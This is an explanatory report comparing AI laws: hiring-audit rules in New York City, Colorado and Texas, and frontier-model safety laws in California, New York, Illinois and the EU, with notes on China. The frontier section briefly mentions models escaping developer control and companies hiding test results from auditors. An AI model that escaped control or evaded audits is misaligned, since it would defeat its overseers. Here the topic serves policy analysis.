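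In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six women in the Parliament. For many of these members, the researchers found only search results or pages bearing their names. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online.

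The researchers also found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier. A site that only links to the software is probably neither its provider nor its deployer, so the ban may not cover it. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of openly released models. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they do business with, because most harm occurs on small sites that are often outside the EU. Regulators can reach a payment company with an office in Dublin or Paris much more easily than the anonymous owner of such a site.

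## Hiring and other decisions about people: an audit law, a risk-tier law and a law of prohibitions

A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains one on its past hires, who were mostly men with unbroken careers. The program may learn to mark down gaps in employment, and so rank women who took time off to raise children below equally capable men. American lawyers call it disparate impact when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, and disparate treatment when the discrimination is deliberate.

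The EU classifies hiring software as high-risk. The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, so cities and states have taken different approaches. New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited. Colorado passed a risk-tier law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination through AI.

### New York City's impact ratio

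New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bans employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. This is formally a conditional prohibition, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), describes it as one. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

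The auditor's main task is to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women.

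The rules accompanying the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) include a worked example in which a tool that screens résumés has a ratio of 0.98 for women overall, and no racial group falls below 0.84. The ratio for Native American women is 0.79, a gap that appears only when sex and race are combined. But this is weak evidence of bias, because the tool selected seven of the 17 who applied, and one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as these women do, if the summary still gives the group's selection rate. This exception is statistically reasonable, but it leaves the smallest groups with the least protection.

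The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a program rates applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer must publish that result but may keep using the program. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule, but applicants keep their right to sue under other laws.

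The audits required under Local Law 144 cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they don't measure discrimination against older or disabled people. The first federal settlement over discrimination by hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

An auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the software company. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens the auditor's independence. The rules also leave a lot to the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if the summary discloses this.

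People in the auditing business see problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their firm's experience of building software for these audits. They say other cities should consider several issues before copying the law, including the reliability of the data, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio itself.

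### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, they spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

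These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law doesn't cover a manager who gives a program's score and an interview equal weight, even if it covers a competitor using the same program. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for the resulting situation, where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that the law doesn't apply.

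The team also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law.

The published reports showed little disparate impact. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But these reports may not be typical. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the researchers could not establish why.

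Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. The penalty for using a tool without a published audit is at most $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation. The researchers put the maximum at $547,500 a year. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives every rejected woman evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more, so some lawyers may reasonably advise a client that breaking the audit law is the smaller risk.

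Most of the employers in the study hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email. The reports also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of those ratios concerned indigenous people.

### The audit of the auditors' regulator

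The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers.

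Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, so the state's auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline and pretending to have one. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the publication of results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city was therefore checking the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply, and nobody reviewed the much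 larger group that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more. The first point is weak, because a department that rarely receives complaints and seldom looks for violations wouldn't have much evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations that didn't depend on them, or to fully investigate the possible violations in the Comptroller's report.

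Enforcement may improve under the department's new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to companies, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits and notices, but an employer with a terrible ratio would still be complying with the law.

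Employers' lawyers now advise clients to prepare for inspections. DLA Piper suggests listing every tool used in hiring and having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the advice out of an opponent's hands in court. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2023) wants rights beyond an audit, so that people know when automated systems make important decisions about them and have a real chance to contest the result or opt out. Local Law 144 requires employers to give candidates that notice and tell them how to request another selection process, but the city's rules don't oblige employers to offer one.

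### Colorado's risk tier, before it took effect

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was much more ambitious. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or strongly influence important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. According to the National Law Review's summary, developers and deployers would have had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act also called for risk management policies, impact assessments and notices to the people affected.

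Reasonable care falls between a test of intent and a test of effect. A company could break the duty without wanting to discriminate, for instance by never checking its program for bias. But a bad impact ratio alone would not have proved a violation if the company had taken sensible precautions. The safeguards test in the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes works similarly.

Nobody will find out whether this approach would have reduced discrimination. Businesses objected that the act was broad, costly and unclear about how to comply, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit then challenged the act, and Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared a replacement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports.

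A bipartisan committee recommended a new approach. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the committee's creation to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. After the committee reported, senators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May 2026. Both chambers had passed the final text by 12 May, with a House vote of 57 to 6 and a final Senate vote of 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it two days later. The law repealed the 2024 act less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

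### What Colorado kept

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law also drops the impact assessments and the term "high-risk". It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. This is still in effect a risk tier, because duties attach to a list of sensitive uses. The duties are lighter and mostly concern what companies must tell people.

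The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers more hiring programs than New York's law does. Under the Colorado law, a program materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking candidates. If a manager gives a program's score and an interview equal weight, the program would be covered in Denver but not in New York.

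From 1 January 2027, a developer must give its customers documents that describe the program's purpose, the kinds of data it was trained on and its known limitations. A deployer must notify people that it uses the program, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the program played. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

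The legislature defined human review strictly. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and the training to do the job. They must also consider the available primary evidence and may not simply defer to the program. But the employer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 50,000 applicants might argue that this excuses it from reviewing most of them. The attorney general must write rules clarifying these duties by the day the duties take effect.

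The attorney general enforces the law. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but it settles how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues under existing discrimination law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it also voids contract terms that make one party cover the cost of the other's own discriminatory acts. This could matter a great deal in hiring, where most employers rent software from companies that know far more about how it works. New York's law, by contrast, places duties only on employers and employment agencies.

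Business got most of what it wanted, though the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) warns clients that the new law still applies to a wide range of decisions. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by xAI could still delay its start. Compared with what the NYCLU wanted for New York, Colorado's law offers notice and some opportunity to contest a decision but doesn't let applicants opt out of the program in advance.

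### Texas and the intent to discriminate

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026. It consists mainly of prohibitions, some of which resemble those in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. For example, government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, and nobody may deploy AI with the aim of encouraging suicide or crime. The law firm Moore & Van Allen emphasises that the act has no risk tiers.

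The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent, but it could still support a case alongside other evidence. For example, an impact ratio of 0.6 could be used together with an email showing that a manager picked the program because it rejected women.

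An earlier draft of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment "or impact", so a biased result could have been enough to violate it. In March 2025 the bill's sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, proposed the softer version that became law, as the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips describes. An official analysis of that version mentions testimony that unchecked AI may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, which the law's ban doesn't cover because it depends on intent.

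Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so Fisher Phillips expected the new ban to change little. Ackie, Flores and colleagues, who also write for employers, conclude in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* that the act places very little of the burden on private businesses. But the act does add penalties. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation. After that, a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that can't be fixed.

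The act's ban protects job applicants, but it's unclear whether a rejected applicant can use the complaints system meant to help enforce it. The act requires a website where a "consumer" can complain, and a complaint made there allows the attorney general to demand information about the AI system. But the act's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context. Individuals also can't sue under the act.

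The act also overrides any local rule on the use of AI, so Houston or Austin can't adopt its own version of Local Law 144. For applicants who face unintentional bias, this may be the act's largest practical effect. Private employers in Texas also don't have to offer applicants any of the rights the NYCLU asked for, because the act's duty to disclose the use of AI applies mainly to government agencies and health care providers.

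### One biased program under all three laws

Suppose the supermarket chain that ranks applicants with a program gets 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. The program marks down career gaps, and as a result it shortlists 500 of the men and 300 of the women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate, 0.30, divided by the men's, 0.50, which is 0.6. Neither the chain nor the software company intended to exclude women, and neither has noticed the disparity.

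| | New York City | Colorado, from 2027 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone calculate the ratio? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What a rejected woman learns | That the chain uses the program, and the ratio if she finds the audit | That the program influenced the decision, and how to ask for a review | Nothing, unless the chain chooses to tell her |
| Does a ratio of 0.6 break the law? | No | No | No, without other evidence of intent |
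| What would break it | Failing to audit, publish or notify | Failing to notify, explain or offer a review | Using the program in order to exclude women |
| Who enforces it | A city department | The attorney general | The attorney general |

In New York, the chain discovers the problem if it obeys the law and the program counts for more than any other criterion. It can then replace the program to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, or publish the ratio and keep using it.

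In Colorado, each of the 700 rejected women should receive an explanation, but none learns how the other 1,999 applicants fared. A woman whose application correctly shows a three-year gap has no factual error to correct, and the right to correction doesn't extend to the program's scores or predictions. A human reviewer might put her on the shortlist, but the program would still treat the next woman with a career gap the same way, and nobody would have to tally the results. Under the 2024 act, the chain would have had to carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment had revealed the ratio and the chain had done nothing, the chain would have struggled to show reasonable care.

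In Texas the chain complies with TRAIGA without doing anything.

A woman in any of these places could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, where the four-fifths rule may help her. She is most likely to have the evidence she needs in New York, if the chain has published its audit.

### Should the law look at intent or effect?

An intent rule is easier on employers, and there are reasonable arguments for it. A company has more control over its intent than over its statistics. Applicants from different groups may differ in average experience, and in a small group chance alone can produce a low ratio, as with the 17 Native American women in the city's example. An employer that feared liability for every low ratio might adjust scores by sex or race, which can itself be discrimination.

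An intent rule can fail with hiring software because responsibility is split among several companies. One collects the data, another trains the program and a third sets the cut-off score. Each may have had an innocent reason for what it did, but the women lose just as many interviews. The rule does cover cruder cases, such as an employer that sets its software to reject everyone over 55, but employers could always discriminate this way without AI, and the law already forbade it.

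A rule based on effect needs someone to measure the effect, and American law separates that measurement from enforcement. *Null Compliance* points out that the federal agency for employment discrimination uses the four-fifths rule but would normally see an employer's figures only after a complaint. New York City's department makes employers publish the figures but has no power to act on bad ones. An effective prohibition would need both the audit and the power to act on it. As things stand, the federal rule also gives employers a reason to hide the audits the city requires.

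Legislators could reduce that conflict by protecting employers that publish a poor result and then fix it. The researchers note that no federal body has offered such protection. Texas has a version of it. Under TRAIGA, a company isn't liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, which gives it a reason to test. But the protection helps little in hiring, since a company without discriminatory intent doesn't need it.

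Turning the four-fifths rule into a strict ban would probably be a mistake, because one more interview can change the ratio a lot. The law could instead require an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 to investigate, and to justify or change the program if the gap is real. That would restore something like Colorado's duty of reasonable care, with an audit to show when it applies.

Meanwhile, the federal government has been moving away from judging discrimination by its effects. Fisher Phillips noted in 2025 that the Texas bill fitted a Justice Department directive to narrow the use of disparate impact claims. That September, the federal housing department withdrew its guidance on disparate impact, according to the National Law Review, although the housing law and the Supreme Court decision behind such claims still stand. If federal officials stop bringing these cases, rejected applicants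 and their lawyers will have to find and use the published ratios themselves.

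## Frontier AI laws: published frameworks, audits and a dropped deployment ban

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the catastrophes such models could cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping their developer's control. Each large developer sets its own limits on these risks, publishes them in a document called a frontier AI framework, and must follow it. None of the laws sets a level of danger at which a model must stay off the market.

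Companies wrote frameworks before any law required them. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), companies began to publish them after 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A framework usually contains capability thresholds at which the company will add safeguards or stop. For example, a model might cross a threshold when it can guide someone with basic training through making a known biological weapon.

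New York's legislators originally wanted to add a limit of their own.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed both houses on 12 June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The model had to contribute to the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

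The ban was conditional. A developer could release a model capable of explaining how to make nerve gas if its safeguards made a disaster unlikely enough. The developer didn't need anyone's approval, but the attorney general could sue if it had misjudged the risk. A court could then impose a penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a later violation, and order the developer to stop. The ban also covered a developer's own use of its model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

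The draft that the New York State Senate received in March 2025 also required an annual independent audit. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on compliance with every duty in the same section, including the deployment ban, and so would have had to consider whether the company had released something too dangerous. Legislators removed the audit before the June vote but kept the ban.

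### How New York dropped the ban

Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the RAISE Act with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the original bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

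The New York State Legislature's amending bill repeals everything the June bill had added and substitutes a new text. The new text omits the deployment ban and a separate duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk.

| | Passed in June 2025 | In effect from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Required safeguards | Enough to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Those in the developer's own framework |
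| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Smallest number of victims | 100 | 51 |
| Theft of a model | Developer reports it if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Developer reports it if it results in death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

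The new rule on theft is a large concession. If a foreign spy agency copied a model's files, the developer generally wouldn't have to tell the state until somebody was hurt, and by then the warning would be much less useful.

Hochul's official reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The ban was vague because the bill didn't settle which risks were unreasonable. Suppose, for example, that a developer estimated a one in 10,000 chance that its model would help cause an attack that killed 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths, fewer than many ordinary products cause, but many people would still object to a company taking that chance with their lives.

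But courts routinely decide whether doctors and car makers have behaved reasonably. The rewritten law is no more specific about how much risk is acceptable, because it lets the developer decide. If vagueness had been the only problem, legislators could have given examples or told an agency to define a threshold.

Industry pressure probably mattered at least as much. Berman and Oberfield write that technology companies lobbied aggressively, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributes the changes partly to industry pressure. The business group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the match with California because it gives companies clearer expectations across state lines. That helps a company that sells the same model in every state.

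The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, won some improvements on California's law, SB 53. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers must also describe their safety measures "in detail", and a new state office oversees the law. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

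### When a company's own limits become law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect a year later. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer's framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any.

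A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million in either state. If the framework promises not to release a model above some threshold, the attorney general can therefore enforce that promise as a red line.

The company can also remove a red line from its framework. Suppose the framework rules out releasing any model that passes a certain weapons test until outside experts have approved the safeguards. The company's new model passes the test, the experts need two more months, and a rival has just launched a competing product. Instead of waiting, the company could delete the promise and release the model. New York's law would allow the release, but the company would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The justification could not include materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and journalists would probably notice the change.

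The law may also discourage clear promises. A company that promises to run twelve specified tests breaks its framework if it runs eleven, but a breach is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate testing". While SB 53 was before the legislature, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee addressed part of this problem with amendments that required developers to include capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. New York's law requires developers to summarise their assessment results. If a company has defined a threshold clearly, the summary should usually show whether a model has crossed it.

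The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. New York's March 2025 draft would have set the first penalty at up to 5 percent of what the company had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or up to $100 million for a company that had spent $2 billion.

New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Its new deputy director, Marc Gilman, used to run compliance at an AI security company. The attorney general, who brings cases under the law, announced a special AI unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

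To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its costs. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. This resembles a licence, but the office doesn't have to be satisfied that the model is safe, whereas it would under the federal bills that require approval before release.

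The White House opposes such state laws, which it calls a conflicting patchwork, and President Trump has created a task force to challenge them in court.

### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how the audits will work. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

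A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. A bad report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but it gives the attorney general a list of possible violations to pursue. Regulators get less in California and New York, which, as the law firm Akerman points out, don't yet have a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework.

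Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation. A company that sells shares must tell investors the truth about its business, but the government doesn't decide whether the shares are a good investment. Similarly, the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer keeps its promises and leaves the public to judge whether those promises are good enough.

When companies are audited against their own frameworks, one that tests more can look worse than one that tests less. If one company promises 20 difficult tests before each release and completes 19, while another promises two easy tests and completes both, only the first company's report will contain a deviation. Yet the first company probably knows much more about its model. Comparing only the audit results would be misleading, so the reports are useful mainly to people who also read the frameworks.

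A compliance audit can still uncover serious problems, such as a company testing an early version of a model and releasing a later one, or a manager approving a release before the test results came in. Outsiders have almost no other way to learn about these problems. New York City's hiring audits have the opposite weakness, because they measure how a program affects applicants but have no limit to compare the results with.

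OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the strongest laws of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers may accept an audit against their own rules more readily than a ban that someone else wrote.

### What auditors need

A compliance auditor may need only documents, staff interviews and test records. To judge the quality of the tests, the auditor would also need the model, preferably with its safeguards switched off, and enough time and computing power to repeat them. Under SB 315, the auditor gets the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Developers and auditors will probably disagree about what that includes, since evaluators already complain about their access under voluntary arrangements.

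Illinois has stricter independence rules for frontier AI audits than New York City has for its hiring audits. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the outcome, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the results, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again. To monitor this problem, a federal bill from July 2026 would require Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

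Auditors must also have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and few people outside the leading companies have it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build that expertise.

Readers of an audit report also need to know how thorough the audit was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They argue that a rigorous audit requires deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish. A yearly compliance audit that relied mostly on a company's own records would be towards the lower end of this scale. It might catch carelessness, but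 a company determined to hide a dangerous test result could probably do so.

An auditor could also judge the framework itself. Under the July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that its sponsor has since revised, licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. The company with two easy tests might then fail. But the verifiers would need a standard for adequacy, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

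### The EU's commitment not to proceed

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could affect the whole EU market or society at large. A voluntary Code of Practice helps providers show that they comply (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

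The code contains the closest remaining equivalent to New York's dropped deployment ban. Companies that sign it commit to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must address the risks first, which may mean restricting the model or keeping it off the market. However, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

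The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. The code also generally calls for outside evaluators to test a model, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified one. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but a company that ignored its own criteria would have trouble showing that it had met that duty. The maximum fine is the same as for a large company that breaches the high-risk requirements.

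| | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2025 bill | The legislature | The developer, then the attorney general | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, and a court order |
| New York, from 2027 | The developer | A state office and the attorney general, without a required audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California | The developer | The state, without a required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
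| Illinois | The developer | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU | The developer, under the code | The AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | Up to 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, and restrictions on the model |

### Why thresholds are hard to specify

To set a capability threshold, a company first describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, then decides which ability would make that possible and designs a test for it. Each step can go wrong. A model might score well on written questions about viruses but be little help in a laboratory, where most beginners fail for practical reasons. It could also fail a test because the testers didn't know how to bring out its full ability.

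Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explain why methods from older industries don't transfer easily to AI. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a plant might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because people use it for almost anything and its mistakes can look like good answers. The EU's code calls for companies to model risk with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and there is no consensus on what they are. California's law also leaves the methods largely unspecified.

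One proposal in the workshop was to write out specific scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital network, and estimate how much an AI model would raise the probability and damage of each. Another was to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, and update it as test results and incidents come in. A company could then set its threshold where the estimated risk becomes too high. Both methods require experts to guess many of the numbers, and they may disagree widely about events that have never happened.

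Much depends on a company's own judgement. Anthropic, for example, has a lower threshold for models that can help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for models that can help with new ones. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

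Under New York's law, Anthropic would have to publish a summary of an assessment like this one and could be fined for lying about it. Under Illinois's law, an auditor could check whether the company had run the tests it promised. Neither law assigns an official to decide whether the company's conclusion was right.

### What researchers think of red lines

Some people who build these models doubt that anyone can draw red lines well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers defined a red line broadly, as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers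 or governments if a system crosses it, so the term covers capability thresholds as well as bans.

Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but were divided on whether red lines would help. Even supporters saw problems. One problem was how to define a red line, since an exact threshold can miss the real danger, while a phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to measure. Software has helped to improve software for decades, so a strict reading of that phrase could outlaw ordinary programming tools.

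One researcher also feared that a red line would either come too early and block useful work or come too late to be useful. Another, at a frontier company, expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" later, because AI might reach it without anything terrible happening. A third thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare".

Almost all of them favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. The three states have taken roughly this approach. However, researchers at frontier companies have an interest in rules that don't stop their work.

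The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. The team invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and an AI system sorted the participants' positions into categories. The interviews are more than a year old, and AI companies have since automated more of their research.

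Transparency is limited because companies may never release the models that matter most. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so outside researchers won't be able to check them.

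## Approval before release: China's filing system and the American bills

A frontier developer in California or New York can release a model without prior approval. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first pass a government check of its answers. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but by December 2026 Congress had three serious bills about such models. One would require approval before release, and the other two would let the government block a dangerous model. The Trump administration had already begun that summer to influence when companies could release their most capable models.

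### What Chinese chatbots may not produce

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also bars violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information.

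These are behaviour red lines, and some are very vague. Almost any criticism of the government could damage the national image, so a provider has to guess what an official would object to.

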